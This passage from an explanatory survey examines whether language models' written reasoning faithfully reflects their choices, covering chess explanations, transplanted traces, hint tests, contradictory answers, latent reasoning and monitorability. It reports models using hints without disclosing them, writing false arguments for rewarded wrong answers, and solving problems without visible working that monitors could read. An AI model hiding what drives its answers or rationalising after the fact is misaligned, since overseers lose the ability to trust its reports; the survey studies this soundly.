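A trace can also cause a move without giving the real reason for it. Suppose a model starts its trace with "Re8 pins the knight" because rook moves to the back row are common in its training data, and then plays Re8 because it has already written "Re8". Replacing that sentence would change the move, so the trace passes the causal test even though the pin had nothing to do with the choice. A good test therefore has to change the stated reason separately from the name of the move.

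### Reasoning transplanted from another decision

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used several of these tests in a simple game. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b receives a text drawing of a 9 × 9 grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step it writes a trace and then moves left, right, up or down.

The researchers first stopped the traces for 1,276 decisions at up to 80 points each and made the model choose a move immediately. The model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35 during the first tenth of the trace, not much above the 0.25 of a blind guess, and 0.92 during the final quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, and in the median decision it settled about halfway through the trace.

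The first half of a typical trace therefore seems to have mattered. In the small models that Cox and colleagues studied, by contrast, a classifier could usually predict the answer before the trace began. The role of the second half is less clear. Words about checking became almost four times as frequent after the preference settled, so the model may have been verifying its choice. Even a genuine check would leave the move unchanged if it found no error.

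Next, Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision (A) with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning trace from another (B), in which the model had made a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave B's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the trace was included, and A's move only 0.13 to 0.17. With 90% of the trace included, the model's top choice was the move from the trace's decision in 68.9% of mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% when the trace and grid came from the same decision. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its move in only 5.8% of cases.

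The result for the shortest transplants is suspiciously strong. Given a tenth of a trace from the wrong grid, the model assigned B's move a probability of about 0.6 or more, but in the first tenth of an ordinary trace it assigned its eventual move only 0.35 on average. The selected pairs may have included too many moves that the model tends to choose anyway. When it ended up moving right, for example, it had given that move a probability of 0.66 before writing anything. The longer transplants are better evidence that the text changed the choice.

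Adding a single sentence could change the model's move. The researchers inserted "Wait, I should double-check this", followed by the claim that the model's second choice was correct. In the 201 cases they analysed, the model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. When that probability was at least 0.95, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

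These experiments show that the text before the answer can cause the action. They are much weaker evidence that the reasons in the text cause it, because the added sentence named a move and gave no reason for it. The decoders in Parfenova's chess study likewise relied mostly on the move's name. Okcu and colleagues also made the model choose immediately after each change, so it had no chance to detect that the transplanted reasoning described another grid. A useful follow-up would add false statements about walls or the key without naming a move, and let the model continue writing before it chooses.

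The researchers also tried to change the move from inside the model. They could predict fairly well how settled the model was on a move from its activity over the last 12 tokens of a trace. But pushing that activity towards a particular move produced the move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Replacing the activity with that from another trace worked in 20.8% of cases. Predicting a decision from activity in one place in the model therefore doesn't show that this activity controls the decision. Similarly, Cox and colleagues' classifier shows that the answer was predictable early, but not what produced it.

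### Hints that the model follows but does not mention

Hint tests check whether an explanation leaves something out. In April 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong. One attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, another put an answer in fake metadata, and a third gave an answer alongside a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system.

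When a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude's did 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the more worrying hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Failing to mention a hint counts against faithfulness only if the hint changed the answer, and models sometimes change their answers without one. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 30 of 100 questions, but would switch to the same option on 6 of them if asked again without a hint. Then the hint caused about 24 of the switches. If the model mentions the hint in 6 answers, that is 20% of all switches but 25% of those the hint caused. Correct hints make this problem worse, because a model that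 got a question wrong may get it right on a second try without help.

A trace that mentions the professor gives one cause of the answer, but other parts of it may still be inaccurate. If a trace leaves out a hint the model used, it is incomplete, even if every statement in it is true.

Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by rewarding correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems. The researchers expected it to rely more on its trace and therefore to mention hints more often. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of their traces. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

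Anthropic acknowledges that the situations were contrived and that the questions may have been too easy to require written reasoning. A model that can answer without writing anything can easily leave out the hint, but on harder problems it may have to write down more of what it uses.

Newer models still follow hints, though recent Claude models do so less often when the hint is wrong. Models tend to mention wrong hints more often than correct ones. The exact rates of acknowledgment are uncertain, since an older and a newer judge model can disagree considerably about whether the same R1 traces acknowledge a hint. For the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the judge gets only a summary of the trace, so a hint missing from the summary may have been in the original.

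### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

A critic could say that hint experiments create the problem they measure. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025, revised 2026), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used ordinary questions instead. They asked whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. They filtered out ambiguous pairs, so the correct answer was yes to exactly one question in each pair.

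Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of those answers, its reasoning was that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each trace sounds reasonable by itself, but together they show the model changing its standard to give the same answer.

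Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 pairs on subjects such as places, books and films, and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- At least 15 of the 20 answers were the same word. A model that always answered correctly would say yes ten times and no ten times.
- Across all questions of that kind, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least five percentage points.
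- The question that the model got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short thinking budget | 0.04% |

The low rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only two pairs, is compatible with Anthropic's finding that the same model usually left out hints, because the two rates have different denominators. Anthropic counted only cases in which the model had used a hint, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the many in which the model had no strong lean to conceal. Their test also detects just one kind of unfaithfulness, so a rate near zero does not show that the traces are faithful in general.

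Changing the order of the names could lead the model to recall different facts, which could then produce the answer. The traces might then accurately report what the model recalled. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, meaning that the model settled on an answer first and then invented reasons for it. In some pairs, the model changed a fact, such as a film's release date, in a way that preserved its answer. They also found that the model's internal activity partly encoded which answer it leaned towards before the trace began. They call this evidence preliminary.

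Models also took illogical shortcuts on hard mathematics problems. A model would jump to a correct conclusion without justifying it and present the step as sound, but it classified the same step as illogical when shown it separately.

This design would transfer easily to chess. An evaluator could ask whether Re8 is better than Re7 and then whether Re7 is better than Re8. If a model said yes both times and gave a different argument each time, at least one argument would not reflect a stable standard for comparing the moves.

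### Chess reasoning in hidden vectors

The tests so far apply to reasoning written in words. Some models can also do part of their reasoning in vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the model's internal state. Normally, a model turns this state into a word and reads the word back as input. In latent reasoning, it feeds the vector directly back into itself, so this part of the reasoning leaves no text to read.

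In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B to play chess. The model first learned to write explanations in five sections, from king safety to possible improvements. Kshirsagar then replaced the first two sections with four hidden vectors, left the other three in words, and used reinforcement learning to reward legal and strong moves. Before and after the reinforcement learning, Kshirsagar altered the vectors and counted how many of the model's moves in 100 positions were legal.

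| What filled the four places | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of matching size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with a shorter input | 44% | 57% |
| Padding, with the original length | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Changing the vectors' contents had almost no effect on legality, except that replacing them with zeros made it collapse, probably because the model had never received such an input. Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning improved the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but did not teach it to use the vectors as a scratchpad.

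The average vector was a weak test because the model's own vectors were almost identical from board to board, with a similarity of about 0.99 out of 1. Random vectors were a much bigger change, so their failure to do harm is better evidence. Tests on written traces also need caution. If an evaluator deletes a trace or replaces it with something the model has never seen, the strange input may cause poor moves, rather than the loss of useful reasoning.

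Kshirsagar did not alter the three sections that remained in words, and these may have supplied what the vectors lacked, so the experiment does not show that written reasoning has no effect on the move. The experiment also gives little evidence about good moves, because the model matched Stockfish's first choice in 9% to 10% of positions, about as often as a random legal move would. Choosing a legal move might not depend on the vectors even if finding a strong one did.

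This is a small study by one independent researcher, with one training run for each version of the model. Kshirsagar discusses contrary evidence from Switch, a latent-reasoning model for mathematics. Its accuracy fell by 9.5 points when its developers used random vectors and by 19 points when they skipped the latent step. They measured this only on problems the model had solved using its own vectors, which may explain part of the difference.

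Kshirsagar's model also wrote explanations that hardly depended on the board. Before reinforcement learning, it often falsely declared checkmate. For two unrelated boards, it wrote that a rook gave "perpetual check" and left the king no escape, in wording that differed only in the rook's square. False checkmate explanations had an average text similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.27 for explanations of ordinary moves on different boards. Explanations that all concern checkmate will naturally share some wording, and the test positions contained no real checkmates for comparison. Still, explanations that stay the same from board to board are unlikely to describe how the model evaluated any particular board.

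### Whether QUEEN's prose chooses its moves

QUEEN's moves scored better than its prose. It might simply copy the move rated highest by Leela, the chess network inside it, and then write a post-hoc explanation. To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues selected 1,000 positions in which at least five moves had win rates within three percentage points of the best.

In positions with five or more near-equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. Its choice was among Leela's other top five moves in 39.1% of the positions and outside the top five in 14.7%. This counts against simple copying, but QUEEN still agreed with Leela 46.2% of the time, whereas a random choice among the near-equal moves would agree at most about 20% of the time. Even a slightly inaccurate copy of Leela's preferences would often pick a different move in such positions.

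QUEEN's disagreement with Leela does not show that its written analysis produced the move, because its language model could combine the information from Leela into a new preference before writing the analysis.

The order of QUEEN's output makes this plausible. The field for its move comes after the prose, but the prose can name the move much earlier. In the sample that Bhaskar and colleagues print, QUEEN writes one paragraph about the position in general and then states that the best move is Qc2. It gives the expected replies and compares two alternatives only after that. This later analysis cannot have influenced the first mention of Qc2, though it could in principle have led QUEEN to put a different move in the final field.

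QUEEN's training encouraged this order. In each round of self-improvement, a program selected the best of QUEEN's candidate moves by comparing evaluations of the resulting positions. It then gave that move to Qwen3.8-27B, which had to explain it. QUEEN thus learned from explanations written after the move was selected. QUEEN's own prose may still affect its choice, but the training did not require that.

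An evaluator could test whether QUEEN's written reasoning produces its moves by making it fill in the move field without writing any prose. If it chose nearly the same moves and kept its rating, the prose would be unnecessary for its playing strength. Another test would replace the opening paragraph with one from a different position while Leela still received the real board. A third would correct the false remark about the knight on f8 in the printed sample's opening paragraph, then ask for a move again to see whether the remark had affected the choice. Bhaskar and colleagues report none of these tests.

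### When the model can solve the problem without writing

Current models make such tests harder because they increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The UK AI Security Institute reports a similar trend in its own tests, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

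The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote no working but solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

A model may not need a trace to find a mate in one such as Re8, so cutting or corrupting the trace could leave the move unchanged even if the trace were accurate. An evaluator should therefore first measure how well the model plays without a trace, then run these tests on positions where writing a trace improves its moves.

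## Reading the two scores together

Once each move and each explanation has its own score, an evaluator can compare the two scores for each position to see whether a model's better moves come with its better explanations.

### The four combinations

The simplest approach is to call each move good or poor and each explanation sound or unsound. A move might count as good if it lowers the win rate by less than 10 points, the cut-off that Bhaskar and colleagues use for mistakes. An explanation might count as sound if it gets nothing important wrong and covers the main point of the position. Each of the four combinations can arise in several ways.

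| Move and explanation | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Good move, sound explanation | The reasoning found the move. Or the model found it some other way and then wrote the standard explanation. |
| Good move, unsound explanation | Luck, especially if few moves look plausible. A misread board on which the same move is also good. A slip that the argument did not need. A process that the text leaves out. A judge that rejects unusual but workable reasons. |
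| Poor move, sound explanation | A good analysis followed by a different move. A slip in writing the move down. A sensible plan that fails to one deep reply. A lenient judge. |
| Poor move, unsound explanation | A misunderstanding of the position, which the text may report accurately. Rambling or circular text. A position too hard for the model either to play or to explain. |

In the Re8 position, answer (a) gives a good move and a sound explanation. Answer (b) also gives a good move, but its explanation is unsound because it relies on a false pin. Answer (c) gives a poor move, and its explanation is unsound because it leaves out the mate. An answer that fully explained the mate but then chose Re7 would combine a poor move with a sound explanation.

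*TRACE* (2026) sorts models' answers in a similar way, by whether the answer is correct and how well the argument is built. It lists several causes of wrong answers with well-built arguments, including false premises, misread questions, outdated knowledge, arithmetic mistakes in the last step, and picking the wrong option after reasoning correctly. False premises are on the list because the score measures the argument's structure, not the truth of its premises. If a sound explanation must also be true, a wrong answer argued from a false premise counts instead as a wrong answer with an unsound explanation.

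A strict definition of completeness matters even more. If a sound explanation must mention the point of the best move, an explanation that argues for a poor move can't be sound. A poor move can then have a sound explanation only when the model argued for one move and played another.

In physics, the definition of an error can make one combination of scores impossible. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had three frontier models solve 79 hard physics questions and labelled the answers and the reasoning separately. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a correct answer and no error in the reasoning, 24 had a correct answer despite an error, and 83 had both a wrong answer and an error. None had a wrong answer without an error, because a wrong answer to such a question is itself a false statement and so counts as an error. These counts give a correlation of 0.81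 between the two labels, which is partly a result of that definition.

### Why two averages are not enough

In this invented example, models A and B each play 200 positions. Each finds 100 good moves and writes 120 sound explanations, so both score 50% for moves and 60% for explanations.

| Model | Good, sound | Good, unsound | Poor, sound | Poor, unsound | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
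| A | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 0.41 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Model A soundly explains 80% of its good moves but only 40% of its poor ones. Model B soundly explains 60% of both, so knowing that its explanation is sound doesn't help predict whether the move is good.

If a, b, c and d are the four counts in the order of the table, the correlation between two yes-or-no scores is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

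For Model A, this is (80 · 60 − 20 · 40) / √(100 · 100 · 120 · 80) = 4,000 / 9,798, or about 0.41. For Model B, the numerator is 60 · 40 − 40 · 60 = 0, so the value is 0.

With the same two averages, anywhere from 20 to 100 of the good moves could have sound explanations, so the correlation could be between −0.82 and 0.82. It can't reach 1 because there are more sound explanations than good moves.

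The difference between the averages doesn't measure the number of mismatches either. It equals (c − b) / 200, so the two kinds of mismatch offset each other. Models A and B both have a difference of 10 percentage points, although A has 60 mismatches and B has 100.

Real results can hide mismatches in the same way. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models 480 puzzles, each with a few pairs of coloured grids. The model had to state the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other and then apply it to a new grid. When OpenAI's o3 saw the puzzles as images and could run code, it stated the intended rule in 40.0% of them and produced the correct grid in 29.2%, a gap of 10.8 points, or 52 puzzles. But the published percentages imply that o3 stated the intended rule and produced a wrong grid in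 94 puzzles, and produced a correct grid without stating the intended rule in 42, for a total of 136 mismatches.

Bhaskar and colleagues also report separate averages for QUEEN's moves, predicted lines and prose. On these averages, QUEEN plays better than Gemini but uses chess concepts less well. The averages don't show whether QUEEN's worst explanations accompany its worst moves.

Beger and colleagues also sorted the rules by hand into three kinds, which allows a fuller table. These are the approximate counts for o3 when it received the grids as text, leaving out three unclear rules:

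| Grid | Intended rule | Different rule that fits the examples | Rule that fails the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 264 | 76 | 23 |
| Wrong | 11 | 61 | 42 |

The correlation is 0.54 if only the intended rule counts as sound, and 0.38 if any rule that fits the examples counts. Neither definition is wrong, but an evaluator who chose between them after seeing the results could make the correlation look stronger or weaker.

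### How difficulty can create a link

A positive correlation doesn't show that good reasoning produced the good moves. Some positions are easy both to play and to explain, and this alone can make the scores rise and fall together.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of the 200 positions are easy and 100 are hard. In the easy positions, a model plays 80 good moves and gives sound explanations for 80% of all its moves. In the hard positions, it plays 20 good moves and gives sound explanations for 40% of all its moves. Within each group, good and poor moves are equally likely to have a sound explanation.

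| Positions | Good, sound | Good, unsound | Poor, sound | Poor, unsound | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 hard | 8 | 12 | 32 | 48 | 0 |
| All 200 | 72 | 28 | 48 | 52 | 0.24 |

The averages are again 50% and 60%. The two scores are not linked within either group, but combining the groups produces a correlation of about 0.24. If Model A had faced the same mix, difficulty would explain more than half of the apparent link between its scores. With no link, 60 of its good moves would have had sound explanations. Difficulty alone would raise that to 72, and the actual number was 80.

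Mazes are a real case where both scores fall as problems get harder. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, and then give a path through the maze. A program could therefore check every step the models wrote. The researchers measured a maze's difficulty by the length of A*'s own record of the search.

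| Length of A*'s record, in tokens | Correct paths | Correct paths with a fully valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The last column covers only the mazes the model solved, so these figures don't give the correlation. They show that a test set mixing short and long searches would contain many successes with valid traces among the short searches and many failures among the long ones. Length may not be the only cause, since the model was trained only on records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and the hardest mazes were also unfamiliar.

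Results can also depend on the type of position. In Parfenova's chess puzzles, GPT-4.1-mini found the reference move in 13.3% of pawn endgames and 10.3% of rook endgames, and a decoder could recover the generated move from nearly half of the masked explanations. In bishop endgames, the model found the reference move 2.5% of the time, and the decoder could recover 25.6% of the generated moves. Recoverability doesn't measure explanation quality, but a quality score could also vary with the type of position.

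### From a mismatch to an unfaithful explanation

Suppose a model plays well and explains badly. It is tempting to conclude that the explanation misreports how the model chose its move. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The model played a good move.
2. The reasons it gave are unsound.
3. Unsound reasons do not lead to good moves.
4. So the stated reasons did not produce the move.
5. If an explanation is faithful, the reasons it states produced the move.
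6. So the explanation is unfaithful.

A parallel argument for poor moves assumes that sound reasons don't lead to poor moves. Scoring can establish the first two steps, and the fifth follows from what "faithful" means. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that unsound reasons don't lead to good moves, which is false in general.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on a related assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A single chess move is far too little evidence of how a model reasoned, because any process that ends in Re8 gets full marks. A model that misreads the board and places the knight on f8 can still play Re8, and if it honestly reports the pin it saw, its explanation is faithful but unsound.

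An honest report of a bad plan is still faithful. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates faithfulness from validity, which is whether a trace's steps are correct and consistent.

Matching scores have the opposite problem. A model that plays Re8 and gives a textbook explanation of the mate gets top marks for both, even if it invented the explanation after choosing the move.

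An explanation can also contain a false remark that does not affect its argument. Yeadon and colleagues examined the 24 physics solutions that reached a correct answer despite an error, and found a serious flaw in the argument for that answer in only two. Of the other errors, eight were in lines of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the conclusion. In one of the two serious cases, part of the question was whether adding a mute to a violin lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that it does, but its reason concerned the amplitude, a different quantity. Mismatches make up 16% of the correct answers if any error makes an explanation unsound, but about 1% if the error must undermine the argument.

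Judges may also reject reasons that work. In the grid puzzles, some rules that missed the intended idea could still produce the correct grid. For a puzzle about finding the middle colour, Claude Sonnet 4 proposed listing the rarest colour codes in order and taking the second smallest. This strange rule gave the right answer, and the model may have used it. In the settings where Beger and colleagues checked, the model's stated rule matched its own grid more than 90% of the time, whether or not the grid was correct.

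So a match in quality between a move and its explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the explanation to be faithful. A mismatch can still be evidence of unfaithfulness if, instead of assuming that unsound reasons never lead to good moves, we show that the stated reasons could not have led to this particular move. One way to check is the masking test in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, in which a reader follows the reasons without repairing them.

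A single good move that the model's stated reasons don't single out may be luck, but a long run of them is unlikely to be. Suppose that in each of 20 positions, the stated reasons fit four legal moves equally well, and only one of the four is good. A player using only those reasons would find about five good moves. If the model finds 15, the probability of finding at least that many by chance is about 4 in a million, assuming the positions are independent. Something that the explanations don't mention must have helped to select the moves.

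This calculation has to include every position in which the stated reasons fit several moves, even those where the model played badly. An evaluator who searched a thousand positions for good moves with very poor explanations would find some even if the model were guessing.

Close variants of one position are especially useful. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on 1,600 grid puzzles, each with ten test grids that follow the same rule. The best model solved 63% of the individual grids, but every model solved all ten in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. One correct grid is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out the rule. However, if a model had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles, so the successes were not scattered at random.

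In chess, an evaluator could make ten versions of the Re8 position with the knight on squares where it can neither interfere nor be pinned. If the model plays Re8 every time and always calls it a pin, luck or a single misreading of the board is unlikely to be the explanation. The model might still mean a back-rank mate and be using the wrong word for it. A rater should check for this before calling the explanation unfaithful, since it could be a badly worded account of the real reason.

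Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on traces that belonged to other mazes. None of the traces it wrote was valid for the maze it was solving, so the stated steps could not have selected its path. It still found a correct path in 83.3% of mazes of the kind it had trained on, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on the right traces. A model trained on paths alone managed only 10.0%, which suggests that learning to write the traces helped, even though they described the wrong maze. So when something unstated selected a move, the text may still have helped the model, though not in the way its words describe.

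### Reporting the result

A judge that knows whether the move was good can create the correlation that an evaluator is trying to measure. Suppose such a judge marks as sound 10 of Model B's 40 unsound explanations of good moves, and marks as unsound 15 of its 60 sound explanations of poor ones. The good moves then have 70 explanations marked sound and 30 marked unsound, the poor moves have 45 and 55, and the correlation rises from zero to 0.25.

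Yeadon and colleagues measured this effect by having eight models look for errors in physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. Knowing the answer raised the models' average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions a model flags and the share of clean ones it passes. With the answer, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions that had wrong answers. They caught 8 points fewer of those that had correct answers but flawed reasoning, with a 95% interval from 20 fewer to 3 more. The prompt had warned them that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888 while missing every error behind a correct answer.

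The researchers then gave seven of the judges false information about the correct answers but left the solutions unchanged. When the prompt presented a solution's wrong answer as correct, the judges flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer. When the prompt contradicted a correct answer, they flagged clean solutions 58 points more often, and in 83% of the new objections they blamed a particular step in the reasoning. Stronger judges were also misled. Claude Fable 5, for example, flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions when given no answer to compare, but only 19% when told that the wrong answer was right.

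A report on moves and explanations can avoid most of these problems if the evaluator works in this order:

1. Define good moves and sound explanations before scoring, and say whether one harmless error makes an explanation unsound. Have several people rate a sample independently. Four raters in Beger and colleagues' study agreed on 84.8% of rules on average, with a kappa of 0.70, so people can apply well-defined categories fairly consistently.

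2. Hide the engine's verdict from the judge. A strong judge could still work out for itself that the move is bad, so it is worth rescoring a sample with a false verdict to see how much the scores depend on it.

3. Report all four counts, with illegal and unreadable moves in a separate row. Readers can calculate the averages and the correlation from the counts, but they can't recover the counts from the averages.

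4. Repeat the table for each level of difficulty, and for each type of position if there are enough. The difficulty rating should come from outside the model, such as from human results on the same puzzles. Two groups may be too few: Bhaskar and colleagues' tactical puzzles run from 609 to 2905 on the Lichess scale, so an "easy" half would still mix very different problems. Parfenova treats endgame types with fewer than ten puzzles as descriptive only, which is a sensible minimum.

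5. Give an interval for every correlation. For Model A's 200 positions, the 95% interval is roughly 0.28 to 0.53, and with 50 positions it would be about 0.16 to 0.66. If several explanations concern the same position, the evaluator should resample whole positions, as Yeadon and colleagues did with their questions, because treating the explanations as independent makes the interval too narrow. Repeated runs help too. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, the overall rates barely moved, but only about 55% of the puzzles got the same kind of rule in all three runs.

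6. Add a causal test, such as changing a stated reason and checking whether the move changes. It should cover good moves with sound explanations as well as the mismatches, since an invented explanation can look perfect. Because such tests can disagree, a conclusion about faithfulness needs more than one of them.

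## Sound reasoning followed by a poor action

A model that explains a position well and then plays badly seems to have known what to do and failed to do it. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap, but they disagree on what counts as knowing. Some judge it by the model's written conclusion, some by a calculation earlier in the text, and others by the model's internal activity. The same poor action can therefore count as a knowing-doing gap in one study and as bad reasoning in another.

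### Where the term came from

Later studies of game-playing models mostly trace the term to *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark of six games. The games range from simple grid worlds to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *BALROG* reported that models "cannot employ the knowledge they possess".

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) describes what looks like a clear case. Models played 1990s video games using only images of the screen. *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening* begins in a room with a door at the bottom. Every model noticed the door but kept pressing "down", wherever its character stood. Llama 4 Maverick even noted that the door was to the character's bottom-left, but it kept pressing "down" and never left the room.

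The researchers argue that poor visual perception cannot fully explain this, because the model also received earlier screens and could have noticed that nothing was changing. But its action did match its latest plan, to move down towards the door. It did not use its own earlier remark that the door was also to the left. It may also not have known how to reach the door, since in a practice game it steered a square through only two of ten small mazes.

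Other failures in the benchmark came from mistakes about the state of the game. In *Doom II*, Gemini 2.0 Flash mistook a dead enemy for a live one and used up its ammunition on it. In *Pokémon Crystal*, GPT-4o overwrote its notes and lost track of its errand. Video games require so many skills at once that a poor action rarely has one obvious cause. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best completed less than 0.5% of the benchmark.

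### A bandit task with a calculable answer

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these difficulties by using a bandit problem. The model chooses between coloured buttons in an imaginary room. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the model doesn't know. The model has 50 presses and can see the reward from every earlier press. It has to balance pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far against learning more about the others.

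A standard method, the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the model has pressed this button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the model learns more about the button. A button that it has never pressed has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button early on.

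Suppose a model has pressed red eight times, blue twice and green never. With t = 10, the scores are:

| Button | Presses | Average payout | Bonus | Score | Label if pressed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.36 | Other |
| Blue | 2 | 0.40 | 1.52 | 1.92 | Greedy |
| Green | 0 | – | Infinite | Infinite | Optimal |

The rule presses green. If green pays only 0.20, its score becomes 0.20 + √(2 ln 11) = 2.39, against 1.95 for blue and 1.37 for red. The rule then presses green again, because one poor payout is weak evidence of the button's average.

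Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. The model played 64 games of 50 steps each. They measured "knowing" by extracting the scores from the model's text and checking whether the highest one belonged to the right button, even if the figures were slightly off. They measured "doing" by calling a press optimal if the button had the highest true score, and greedy if it had the highest score only among the buttons already tried. This use of "greedy" is unusual, since in the example it applies to blue even though red has the best average.

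The model's calculation identified the right button in 87% of steps according to the paper's main text, or 89% according to its appendix. After a correct calculation, the model made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the optimal one 21% of the time, though the paper's introduction gives 64% for greedy choices. The 58% and 21% may be shares of all steps rather than of steps with a correct calculation, in which case about 24% of correct calculations led to the optimal press. On either reading, the model usually calculated correctly and then pressed the wrong button.

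### What the model got wrong

Once a model has pressed every button, the best button it has tried is also the best overall, so pressing it counts as optimal. Every greedy mistake must therefore have happened while at least one button was still untried. The 58% measures the specific failure of returning to a button the model has already tried when the rule requires a new one.

The mistakes are also not independent. A model that leaves the same button untried for 40 steps adds 40 mistakes to the total. To be counted as knowing the answer in those steps, it only had to recognise that an untried button has an infinite score, which takes little calculation.

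Schmied and colleagues print an example answer that shows where the reasoning broke down. After 11 presses of blue and green, Gemma2 27B calculated scores of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green. The correct values are 1.58 and 1.62, but the errors hardly matter, because the model also gave the other buttons infinite scores and wrote "We'll explore these later" next to them. It then stated that green had the highest score and pressed it.

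The press matches the model's stated conclusion, but that conclusion contradicts the scores in the same text. A reader who stopped at the calculation would see sound reasoning followed by a poor action, even though the reasoning had already gone wrong in the conclusion. Schmied and colleagues don't report how often the press matched the stated conclusion, so their percentages can't be used to separate cases where the model drew the wrong conclusion from cases where it acted against its conclusion.

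In poker, where the final decision almost always matched the action, Wang traced the errors through the models' text. In 37.8% of the errors, the model's estimate of its chance of winning was off by more than 15 percentage points. In 33.4%, the model had plausible numbers and the correct rule but gave a decision that didn't follow from them, much as Gemma2 did. The remaining 28.8% were borderline cases.

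Smaller models often reason too poorly for a knowing-doing gap to appear. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test with three options and found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified the best one in only 13.7% of steps. Random guessing would do better, so many answers probably contained no usable calculation. When the model identified the best option, it chose that option 41.6% of the time, not much more than the 33% expected by chance. A version trained to read research papers identified the best option in 16.5% of steps and then chose it 50.3% of the time.

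### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller Gemma2 models, which have 2 and 9 billion parameters. The reward was the payout of each press, with a penalty for answers that contained no valid action. The reward did not depend on whether the written reasoning was correct.

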